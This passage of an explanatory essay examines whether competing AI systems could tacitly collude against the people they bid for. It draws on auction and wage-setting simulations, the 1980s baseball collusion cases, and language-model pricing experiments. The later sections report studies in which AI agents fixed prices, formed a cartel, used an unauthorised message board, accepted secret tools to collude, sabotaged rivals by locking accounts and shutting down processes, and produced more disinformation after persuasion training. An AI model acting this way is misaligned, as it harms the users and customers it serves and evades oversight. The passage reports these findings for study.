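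Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the German bidders, argue that the low price was the competitive outcome under the auction's rules and required no collusion, open or tacit. In their model, two equally matched companies do best by claiming five blocks each and defending them. Taking a sixth block is pointless because the rival takes one back at a higher price. The rules reinforced this, since a company that had reduced the number of blocks it was bidding for couldn't increase it again.

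Likewise, if people offered their support in separate lots, for example region by region, in an open ascending auction, two AI bidders could divide the lots through their bids and stop bidding early. Klemperer proposes ending such auctions with a round of sealed bids, so that bidders can no longer respond to each other. That would remove the signals the German companies used, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs bid low in sealed first-price auctions without any signals.

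## Employers that stop outbidding each other for workers

An employer that posts a wage is bidding for people's labour, and labour is one of the things an AI system might need from people. Wage-setting programs are therefore a closer parallel to AI systems competing for human support than programs that set shop prices are.

### Two employers on a simulated platform

Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2023), in *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms*, simulated two employers that hire people for small online tasks. Real platforms have more employers, but a few of them dominate. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, about a tenth of employers post around 98 per cent of the tasks.

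The simulated market has 104 workers, and each produces 30 for whichever employer hires them. Workers differ in how strongly they prefer one employer's tasks to the other's. They take the offer that suits them best, or neither. As long as every worker finds at least one offer acceptable, an employer that pays w₁ while its rival pays w₂ hires

L₁ = 52 + 5 × (w₁ − w₂)

workers and earns (30 − w₁) × L₁. At the competitive benchmark both employers pay 19.6, and by this formula each earns about 541 a round. If they set wages jointly to maximise their total profit, both pay 5.2, the lowest wage at which nobody turns down work, and each earns about 1,290. The whole increase comes out of the workers' pay. Either employer could still gain by offering more. If one offered 12.4 while its rival stayed at 5.2, it would hire 88 of the 104 workers and earn about 1,549.

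Each employer sets its wage with a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of separate estimates with a neural network. The network takes the previous round's wages as input and estimates the value of each of 28 possible wages between 2 and 23.6.

### What experience replay changed

Deep Q-networks normally use experience replay, which means they train on a sample of past rounds rather than only the latest one. Here each program stored its last 100,000 rounds and trained on a random 32 of them after every new round. Dawid and colleagues ran the market 100 times with replay and 100 times without it, with 500,000 rounds per run.

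Wages settled near 19.6 in the vast majority of runs with replay. Every run without replay ended well below that, and most ended near 5.2, nearly three quarters lower.

When Dawid and colleagues made the workers' preferences so strong that the employers no longer competed for the same people, the programs found the most profitable wage both with and without replay. The programs without replay therefore weren't simply bad learners; they departed from the benchmark only when they learned alongside a rival that was also learning. Dawid and colleagues don't explain in detail why replay makes the difference. One possibility, based on Banchio and Mantegazza's theory of the auction programs, is that training on a random sample of old rounds weakens the correlation between the two programs' errors, but the simulation doesn't test this.

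Switching off replay changed the age of the training data, but it also made the network adjust to one round at a time instead of 32, which makes learning more erratic. In further tests, a memory of only 100 rounds kept wages well above 5.2, though not always at the competitive level.

Wages were also higher when there were more employers. With four or five, wages came close to the competitive benchmark even without replay. But the pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues still kept prices high with four sellers.

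Replay is a standard feature of deep Q-networks, so these results are fairly reassuring about employers that use one in its usual form. But an employer that knew about the results would have a reason to switch replay off, since profits more than double if both employers end up at 5.2. Both employers used the same version in every run, so it remains unclear whether one could lower wages by itself.

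### Secret wages did not protect the workers

Platforms differ in whether employers can see each other's wages. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, employers post fixed wages in public. On Upwork, workers bid for tasks, and only the worker and the employer know the wage they agree on. Dawid and colleagues simulated the second design by letting each program see only its own previous wage and its own profit.

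This secrecy made little difference, although in theory it should have made collusion harder. Wages again ended near 5.2 without replay and near 19.6 with it.

In the secret design, the program has no record of its rival's wage, so the low wages cannot depend on a rule such as "raise my wage if my rival raised its wage". The auction programs with no memory at all also bid low. Dawid and colleagues do not report forcing one employer to raise its wage to see how the other responded, so it is uncertain whether the programs that could see each other's wages used threats. People selling their support could keep offers secret, which should hinder bidders that rely on retaliation but may do nothing against programs that reach low offers another way.

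### Baseball clubs stop making offers

American baseball clubs are a real example of employers that stopped outbidding each other. Until the mid-1970s, a player's contract tied him to one club for as long as it wanted him. An arbitrator ended this in 1975, and the clubs and the players' union then agreed that anyone with six years' service could become a free agent, able to sign with any club once his contract ran out. *Moving Past Collusion in Major League Baseball* (Edelman, 2008) reports that the average salary rose from $50,000 to more than $370,000 over the next ten years.

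After the 1984 season, 26 of 46 free agents changed clubs. Only four did a year later, according to *In the Matter of the Arbitration Between Major League Baseball Players Association*, Quimbee's summary of the first case. Kirk Gibson of the Detroit Tigers was the best position player available that winter. The Kansas City Royals took him bird hunting, then told his agent they weren't interested. Every other club his agent contacted gave a similar answer, and Gibson went back to Detroit.

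The Seattle Mariners needed a veteran catcher and could have signed Steve Yeager as a free agent. Instead, Edelman reports, they waited until he had re-signed with the Los Angeles Dodgers, then traded a pitcher for him and took over his $600,000 contract. A club pursuing only its own interest would have had little reason to give up a pitcher for a player it could have had for his salary alone.

This restraint was partly explicit. On 22 October 1985 the owners met in St. Louis, where their head of labour relations, Lee MacPhail, showed them that they owed $40 million to $50 million to players who had already left the league. In a memo, he urged them to exercise self-discipline. The House Judiciary Committee's *Baseball Fans and Communities Protection Act of 1994* (1994) repeats an owner's account that the commissioner, Peter Ueberroth, closed a meeting by telling the owners that they all agreed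 they had a problem, so "Go solve it." The Los Angeles Times reported in *Wanted* that Ueberroth also informally polled the owners on how many clubs meant to avoid long contracts.

The clubs may have needed meetings and a central office because there were too many of them to coordinate just by watching each other. By the formula for equal bidders given earlier, 26 bidders that compete once a year can keep bids down without communicating only if the interest rate is below 4 per cent. The formula fits clubs bidding for many different players only roughly, but tacit restraint also failed in Dawid and colleagues' simulation, with just four or five employers.

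### How arbitrators inferred concerted action

The players relied on a clause in their collective agreement with the clubs. It required each player and each club to make free agency decisions individually, for its own benefit, and barred players from acting in concert with other players, and clubs with other clubs. The owners had asked for the ban because they feared that free agents would negotiate their pay together, as two Dodgers pitchers, Sandy Koufax and Don Drysdale, had done in 1966. The union's leader, Marvin Miller, agreed on condition that the ban applied to both sides, according to *The Empire Strikes Out* (Beitler, 2007).

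The union filed its first grievance early in 1986. The clubs replied that each had learned on its own from bad experiences with long contracts, that baseball was losing money, and that this group of free agents was less attractive than earlier ones. Their lawyer, Barry Rona, added that nothing in the agreement required a club to bid.

Arbitrator Thomas Roberts ruled for the players in September 1987. He reasoned that the free agents must have been worth something to other clubs at some price, yet no offers came. Clubs showed interest in a player only after his old club had announced that it didn't want him back. Edelman notes one exception, an unusually secretive offer to the catcher Carlton Fisk. Roberts regarded the pattern "in itself" as a strong indication of concerted action. He also noted that the Royals' interest in Gibson had cooled just as the owners and general managers were meeting.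 Accounts differ on how much direct proof he had. Edelman writes that Roberts treated MacPhail's memo as nearly conclusive evidence, while *Arbitrator Rules Baseball Owners Guilty of Collusion*, in the Los Angeles Times, found no clear-cut evidence of conspiracy in the decision.

The second winter came closer to tacit collusion. The clubs argued that nobody could show a meeting of minds for 1986–87, and the new arbitrator, George Nicolau, accepted that there was less evidence of a formal agreement than before. But he concluded that "everyone knew" there was to be no bidding before 8 January for players whose old clubs wanted them. A club that had not re-signed its player by that date had to wait until 1 May to do so. The clubs had a simple rule that each could follow and check without further discussion, much as Mannesmann and T-Mobil each kept to its own five blocks of spectrum.

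But the clubs did discuss signings with each other. When the Philadelphia Phillies considered signing Detroit's catcher, Lance Parrish, the president of the American League and the owners of two other clubs separately asked the Phillies' president not to. Parrish eventually moved, and so did Andre Dawson, who publicly offered to sign a blank contract with the Chicago Cubs. The Cubs filled in $500,000, well below his previous salary. The clubs cited both moves as proof of competition. Nicolau thought they showed the opposite, because a star in a competitive market wouldn't have to let a club set his salary.

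In the third winter, clubs made offers again, but the offers were oddly similar. The clubs had set up an "information bank" that showed each club what the others had offered a player. A club could avoid bidding more than it needed to and could notice if another club started bidding competitively. Nicolau ruled in 1990 that the bank violated the clause, since the clubs' joint representative ran it for all of them.

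Two wage-setting programs would not hold meetings or make phone calls. Roberts's reasoning about the missing offers could still apply to them, but he never had to decide a case on conduct alone. Antitrust law's test for an agreement is a separate obstacle, discussed in a later section.

### What the players lost and recovered

*Collusion Said to Cost $90 Million* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that consultants working for the union estimated players' losses from collusion at $20 million to $30 million in 1986 and $50 million to $60 million in 1987. Total pay in 1987 was $296 million, so on these figures players earned around 15 per cent less that year than they would have under competition. The estimate comes from one party to the dispute, but the trend in pay also suggests that collusion held pay down. Total pay fell by 2 per cent in 1987, after growing by 11 to 13 per cent in each of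 the three previous years. Falling demand for players is an unlikely explanation, because baseball's revenue grew from about $700 million in 1985 to $1 billion in 1988.

The arbitrators awarded $10.5 million for the first winter and $102.5 million for the next two, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Owners' Penalties Multiply* (1990). In late 1990 the clubs settled all three cases for $280 million, which also covered interest and damages still to be assessed. Some players got a second chance at free agency, and Gibson used his to join the Dodgers for $4.5 million over three years.

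The settlement compensated the players without punishing the clubs. The House Judiciary Committee pointed out that antitrust law, from which the courts had largely exempted baseball, would have allowed triple damages. The players obtained the same deterrent by contract, in a new agreement that made the clubs pay triple damages for any further collusion. But such agreements expire. *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026) reports that the latest talks between the league and the union ended without a new agreement, and that the league locked the players out on 2 December 2026.

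### What exposed the clubs

The players could show that bidding had stopped because they had a decade of records from when teams still bid. Moves fell from twenty-six one winter to four the next, a drop that needed explaining. People bargaining with AI systems might have no earlier period of competition to compare against. If the systems made low offers from the start, there would be no drop to raise suspicion. The systems may also know far better than people do what a competitive offer would be.

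The players also had a union that could put the evidence together. Each agent knew only that his own client wasn't getting offers, but the union could see that the same thing was happening to everyone, and it filed its first grievance for 139 players at once. Since 1968 it had been able to take disputes to a neutral arbitrator instead of the commissioner. The clubs dismissed the arbitrator, Roberts, during the first case over a ruling on drug testing, and another arbitrator had to reinstate him. Without an independent arbitrator whom the clubs couldn't remove, the record of offers might have done little for the players.

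Even so, the first ruling came only after the clubs had held back from bidding for a second winter. By September 1990 no player had received any money, and many had already stopped playing. The union could secure better terms for later seasons, but that remedy would not help people whose support an AI system needed only once.

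## Language models as sellers and bidders

The pricing and auction programs discussed so far started with no knowledge of markets, and many needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has been trained on vast amounts of text, including a great deal about rivals and price wars. It can set a firm's prices after a few lines of instructions in plain English. AI systems that bid for human support would probably be more like these models than like Q-learning programs.

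### Two sellers told to maximise profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

In each of 300 rounds, each model received its production cost, the most that any customer would pay, and up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous round, because no other memory carried over. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was also a program. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

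Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the model to explore many pricing strategies. In the first, they added that it should not do anything that undermined profitability, and in the second, that a seller who charges less than the competitor usually sells more.

Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, they were sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, prices were substantially lower, averaging 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the sellers captured about 55 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. A shop owner might never notice the change of emphasis that moved prices, and it gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether undercutting usually sells more, it answered yes 20 times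 out of 20 with either version.

Fish and colleagues rewrote the second version of the prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Such impatience should in theory make collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed, and the models' plans mentioned price wars more often than before.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79. The sellers captured 43 per cent of the profit gap on average, or 60 per cent going by the median profit. That is less than GPT-4 achieved with the same instructions, but still far above the competitive level.

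Asking a model whether it will collude does not prevent collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it replied that it would not and that price fixing is illegal and unethical in many places. Several merchants could each accept that assurance in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices.

### Plans that warn against price wars

The models wrote down their plans, so Fish and colleagues could check whether the models were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one.

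To test whether such sentences influence prices, Fish and colleagues went back to rounds 2 to 13 of every run, replaced a model's plans with a single warning against price wars, deleted its insights, and let it choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the warning raised prices by 0.039 on average. When they inserted advice to undercut the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. They deleted the insights in both tests, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

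The plans therefore affect prices, although the change of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The warning had a larger effect on models with the second version of the instructions (0.058) than on those with the first (0.020). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the first version already made the models more inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention it.

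The models also reacted to each other's prices, but only slightly. When a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, a model's price in the next round was about 0.01 lower with the first version and about 0.002 lower with the second. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues punished undercutting far more heavily. However, the GPT-4 figures come from ordinary play, not forced price cuts, so they don't show whether undercutting would have been profitable. The models may have been avoiding price wars that their competitors would not have started.

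Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learning programs stopped colluding when they met an unfamiliar partner. This is a weaker objection here because these sellers had no shared history before the first round. Two AI systems bidding for human support might likewise hold back in their bids, starting with their first encounter, before either had learned what the other would do.

### Bidding in a first-price auction

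In an appendix to the same paper, Fish and colleagues describe the language-model experiment closest in form to a contest for human support. They had pairs of GPT-4 bidders compete in 300 first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment. After each auction, both bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won.

The auction experiment also used two versions of the instructions, with 12 runs of each. In one, bidders were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and in the other, that higher bids win more often. Those reminded about winning bid roughly the item's full value and made an average profit of 0.6 per cent of that value. Those reminded about payments often bid well below the full value and made an average profit of 11.5 per cent.

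The seller receives whatever the two bidders don't keep, which is about 99 per cent of the item's value in one case and 77 per cent in the other. If human support were worth 100 to each bidder, people would receive 99 or 77 depending on one clause in the bidders' instructions. The bidders' owners would write that clause and would have every reason to choose the version that pays people less.

Even the lower figure is far above what Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders paid. But those bidders competed almost fully once they were shown the lowest winning bid. The GPT-4 bidders had that information from the start, so disclosure alone was evidently not enough to make them compete fully. Fish and colleagues didn't repeat the inserted-plan test with the bidders, so it is unclear whether worry about a bidding war held the bids down.

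### Sellers with different goals or information

Real competitors rarely use the same model, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied these features one at a time. It used the same market but a smaller, openly available model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and stated a discount factor in each seller's instructions. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

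Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two with a discount factor of zero charged the competitive price. A patient seller paired with an impatient one settled at 1.62, 10 per cent above the competitive price. An explicit instruction to ignore the future thus affected prices, unlike the vaguer preference for early profit in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

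Unequal information lowered prices further. When one seller could see only its own prices, sales and profits, the average price was 1.58, or 7 per cent above the competitive price. In a typical run, that seller held its price at 1.60 while the better-informed seller charged 1.55 to take some of its customers.

Keppo and colleagues explain this with a version of the usual condition for collusion, in which a rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ. Applied to the earlier example of two bidders for human support, their formula says that restraint holds if

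d ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

The threshold discount factor is 0.50 if the rival always notices a higher offer and 0.67 if it notices half the time. If it never notices, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. However, Keppo and colleagues withheld information from only one seller, so they didn't test full secrecy, which had made little difference in Dawid and colleagues' simulation of employers.

Coordination failed altogether when a language model faced a Q-learning program. Prices didn't settle within 1,000 rounds. In the final round, the lower of the two prices averaged 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8 per cent above if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues argue that the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to keep prices stable. But the collusion may have ended simply because the program had trained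 with another Q-learning program and now faced a different partner.

### More sellers, measured against the right benchmark

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as sellers are added, with prices 11 per cent above the competitive level for four sellers and 3 per cent for five. But they compare every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the demand formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

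| Sellers | Final price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Measured against the corrected benchmark, the group of four sellers kept prices as far above the competitive level as the group of two did. The group of three charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though sellers might also settle on 2.00 because it is a round number. The group of five never reached a stable price, but even its lowest price in the final round was about 15 per cent above the competitive level. Adding bidders for human support might therefore help people less than the original percentages suggest.

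### Instructions not to collude

Keppo and colleagues then tested GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, five times in each condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, or 57 per cent above the competitive price. This was more than a monopolist would charge, and many customers stopped buying. The sellers captured only about a seventh of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, according to the demand formula, so customers lost far more than the sellers gained.

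When Keppo and colleagues told the same sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the price fell to 1.04, barely above the production cost of 1 and well below the competitive benchmark. Each seller earned about a tenth of what it would have earned under ordinary competition. With unequal information, the price was 1.44, just under the benchmark. The instruction made the patient sellers behave much like impatient ones, since two GPT-5-mini sellers with a discount factor of zero had charged 1.05 without it.

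A single sentence in the instructions that ends collusion would be an easy remedy, but Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to include it and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have. The remedy also may not work in every setting. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but external enforcement did.

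### Markets of different models

AI systems competing for human support might come from different developers, and Lee's experiment tests whether this alone would keep them competing. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four developers: Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers with the same instructions and information and no way to communicate. Lee tested every possible market with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each model. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

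The table shows the averages for the last 50 rounds. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Sellers | Share of the profit gap captured | Average price | Runs with stable prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
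| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, where so few customers bought that profits collapsed. The negative figure for these sellers therefore doesn't mean they competed. Four of the Gemini runs had a similar problem, because all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00.

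Opening prices explain much of the rest. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving, so markets that started higher tended to settle higher. This made Gemini the price leader. Two Gemini sellers raised a DeepSeek market from 24 to 73 per cent of the profit gap.

In the mixed market of Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers led on price, charging 1.85, but captured 59 per cent of the gap, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and captured 87 per cent. In direct pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

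Once prices had settled, Gemini's sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude's only 18 per cent. Yet Lee calculates that a seller that dropped its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. High prices seem to have lasted because the models rarely tried to profit by undercutting them, much as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue for Q-learning.

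Across all markets, mixed groups captured 31 per cent of the gap and groups of identical models 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee's evidence on particular pairs is also weak given the number of comparisons. The clearest case is the market with one seller of each kind, where prices were close to competitive levels, so customers kept most of the benefit of competition.

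### Do the two studies conflict?

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile when sellers differ, while Lee finds that mixing models doesn't reduce it in general. The two studies mostly varied different things. Keppo and colleagues gave the sellers different discount factors, information or kinds of learning program, while Lee changed only the language model and kept goals and information the same. Keppo and colleagues ran one comparable test, pairing their usual model with a version less than half its size. Prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level, which agrees with Lee's finding.

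The studies differ more on how the number of sellers affects collusion. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a fourth seller weakens it, but Lee's markets of four Claude or four Gemini sellers captured more than 70 per cent of the possible gain. Much of this difference probably comes from the model used, since Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged 1.51, not far from the 1.63 that Keppo and colleagues found with a DeepSeek-derived model. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as developers release new ones. People therefore could not rely on four bidders, or on bidders from rival companies, to prevent collusion without testing how those particular systems behave together.

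### When the models can talk

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports a wider set of experiments on groups of AI agents, including one in which 45 agents shared a forum while they searched for security flaws in software. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese-language account of the study, agents can reach collusive prices through public signals without communicating directly, as the petrol stations in Perth did. 冷眸 also reports that in other settings, agents with conflicting goals sabotaged each other, locking accounts and shutting down processes before they had identified the source of the conflict.

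AI agents have colluded explicitly in Vending-Bench, a test by the AI security company Andon Labs. In its competitive version, each agent runs a simulated vending machine at the same location, which should lead to price wars. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents formed a cartel instead. Fish and colleagues note that these agents could communicate other than through prices, and did so to collude. The case is therefore weak evidence about tacit collusion, but it suggests that a profit target can be enough to make agents collude when they can communicate.

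Agents may also communicate where nobody intended them to. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would accept a secret advantage in two four-player games, one about bluffing at cards and one about a shared resource. They offered models either a secret line to another player or a secret hint for the two of them, and described the offer as unfair to everyone else. Ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98 per cent of the time.

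The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. This blocked some alliances, because both partners had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint every time but nearly always chose Claude as its partner, so only 3 per cent of its offers led to an alliance. One bidder that refuses to collude could protect people in the same way, as long as the others need its cooperation.

But the refusals depended on how Zeng and Rudzicz described the offer. When they left out the words about unfairness, Claude accepted the secret channel every time and the hint about half the time. Claude had also refused tools that were openly available to all players on equal terms, so its earlier refusals did not reliably show that it could tell collusion from legitimate help.

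## A theorem on how competition between AI systems can serve the user

In the experiments so far, rival AI systems sometimes competed and sometimes held back. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that if the systems' goals meet one condition, competition can give a user almost everything a perfectly aligned system would, even when every available system is badly misaligned. The theorem formalizes the hope that people can gain by playing AI systems off against each other, and one line of its proof shows where tacit collusion could undo the result.

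### Biases that cancel out

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults AI systems about treatments. Each system prefers good treatment, other things being equal, but also favours the drugs of the company that built or sponsors it. The doctor can't trust any of them alone. But each company gains prescriptions only at another's expense.

Suppose there are two drugs and two systems. Each system's utility is the doctor's utility plus a bonus of 0.4 if she picks its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug she picks, one system gets the bonus, so the average of the two systems' utilities is always the doctor's utility plus 0.2, and it therefore ranks the drugs as she does.

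In general, let u be the user's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of k AI systems. The condition is that there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ e

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. Collina and colleagues call this approximate market alignment. Put geometrically, the user's utility is within e of the convex hull of the systems' utilities (the set of all their weighted averages), give or take a constant. Nobody needs to know the weights. Adding a system never makes the condition harder to meet, since the new system can have a weight of zero.

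Biases that point the same way don't cancel. If the doctor could also prescribe nothing, the average in the example would be 0.2 too high for both drugs and correct for no drug. The best choice of c offsets half of that 0.2 and leaves an error of e = 0.1.

The condition could also hold because developers all aim at the user's utility and miss at random, so that their errors average out. With ten actions and ten states, Collina and colleagues' formula guarantees e = 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence only when there are about 415 systems with independent errors. A market with a handful of developers would have to rely mostly on conflicting interests to meet the condition.

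### The proof

In the simplest version of the game, each system commits to a conversation rule, which determines its response at every point in any conversation, as a released model with fixed weights does. The user evaluates all the rules, picks the system that serves her best and uses only that one. Each system's gain depends on what she then does, regardless of which system advised her. In equilibrium, no system can do better by changing its rule if the others keep theirs.

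Let B be the user's expected utility with a perfectly aligned system, and let V be her expected utility in equilibrium. The theorem is that V ≥ B − 2e. To prove it, suppose that V < B − 2e.

1. Any one system could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned system would use. The user would then choose that system, because it offers her B and the best she has now is V. What she did next would not depend on which system had switched.
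2. In equilibrium, no system gains by switching. Each system's utility under the aligned rule is therefore no higher than its utility in equilibrium.
3. Multiply each system's inequality by its weight and add them up. The weighted sum of the systems' utilities under the aligned rule is no higher than the weighted sum in equilibrium.
4. By the condition, the first sum is at least B − c − e, and the second is at most V − c + e.
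5. So B − c − e ≤ V − c + e, which gives V ≥ B − 2e and contradicts the starting assumption.

Put less formally, if the user did much worse than she would with an aligned system, the AI systems would also do worse on a weighted average. At least one of them could then gain by serving her properly.

The condition protects her only if the systems also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' utilities add up exactly to hers. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible enough to win an acquittal. The judge averages 5/3, the same as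 if she had convicted everyone without listening. If the lawyers respond to each other, she gets the full 2 in every equilibrium.

### Tests of the condition and the result

To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its ratings as the user's utility. They created 100 slightly different AI systems by paraphrasing the instruction. In a second test, the user's utility was the average rating real viewers gave each film, and the systems were created from 100 paraphrases of an instruction to rate films like a typical viewer.

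The best weighted average of the systems had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single system for moral judgments and 71 per cent lower for films. Its typical error was about 31 and 46 per cent lower, respectively. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, which could be much bigger than the typical one. A simple average of all 100 systems did poorly, and on films it did worse than the best single system. If the errors had been independent, a simple average should have come close to the truth, so the paraphrased systems probably shared many of their errors.

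Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six systems. The user got at least B − 2e even in the worst equilibrium, and in some games she got exactly that, so no better general bound is possible. Adding a second system usually improved her outcome significantly. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition did not always help when the condition failed.

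Another simulation traced how systems might reach an equilibrium. Each system began with the rule it most preferred. Any system the user had not chosen could then offer a new rule if both the system and the user preferred it to the current one, and this continued until no such offer remained. The systems improved their offers whenever doing so immediately benefited them, so the simulation could not have produced tacit collusion.

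### Users who misjudge what they are offered

Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. Among other things, it assumes that the user can work out how well each system would serve her and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her. In one variant of the theorem, she needs only to report her beliefs honestly and tend to choose better actions over worse ones. But this variant requires extra assumptions about who knows what, and extremely long conversations. With ten possible actions, its formulas guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1, with a 1 per cent chance of failure, only after about 3 quadrillion rounds.

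Less careful users may reward the wrong things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. After one type of training, for example, the Qwen model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 per cent of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In both exceptions, disinformation fell in the Llama model's social media posts. These audiences judged single messages, whereas the user in the theorem knows how well each system would serve her over many decisions. People choosing which AI system to support might be more like El and Zou's audiences, especially if they chose only once.

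### Many users and personalised models

The original theorem covers one user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different goals. The extension assumes that each system's utility splits into a separate part for each user, and that each user's utility is close to a non-negative weighted sum of the systems' parts for her. If systems can adopt a different rule for each user, every user gets close to what a perfectly aligned system could give her using the information that all the systems share. The proof applies the steps of the original proof to one user at a time.

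The guarantee can fail if each system must treat all users alike. This example uses the payoffs from the proof with specific numbers. Ann and Ben each need to know which of 20 options is right. Each gets 1 for picking it, 0.1 for not choosing, and nothing for a wrong choice. Guessing yields 0.05 on average, so without information neither chooses. Two AI systems know the answer. System A gains 1 if Ann picks the right option and 3 if Ben doesn't choose, perhaps because the answer would lead Ann to its owner's product and Ben away from it. System B gains 1 if Ben picks the right option and 3 if Ann doesn't choose.

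If A has to tell both users or neither, it gains 1 and loses 3 by speaking. The same is true of B, so silence is an equilibrium and each user gets 0.1. With personalised models, A tells only Ann and B tells only Ben, and each user gets 1.

Survey data suggest the condition for personalised models is easier to meet than the stronger one Collina and colleagues use for systems that treat everyone alike. They treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The fit improved as they added models, but some groups remained harder to match, including people who described themselves as very conservative. Fitting errors were 30 to 40 per cent larger for the stronger condition.

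### When the same systems meet again

Both papers analyse a single round in which the systems commit to their rules. The argument below extends the model to repeated rounds.

Step 2 of the proof assumes that a system would switch to the aligned rule whenever switching benefited it in the current round. This may not hold if the systems interact repeatedly, because one of them might give up that immediate benefit to avoid later retaliation.

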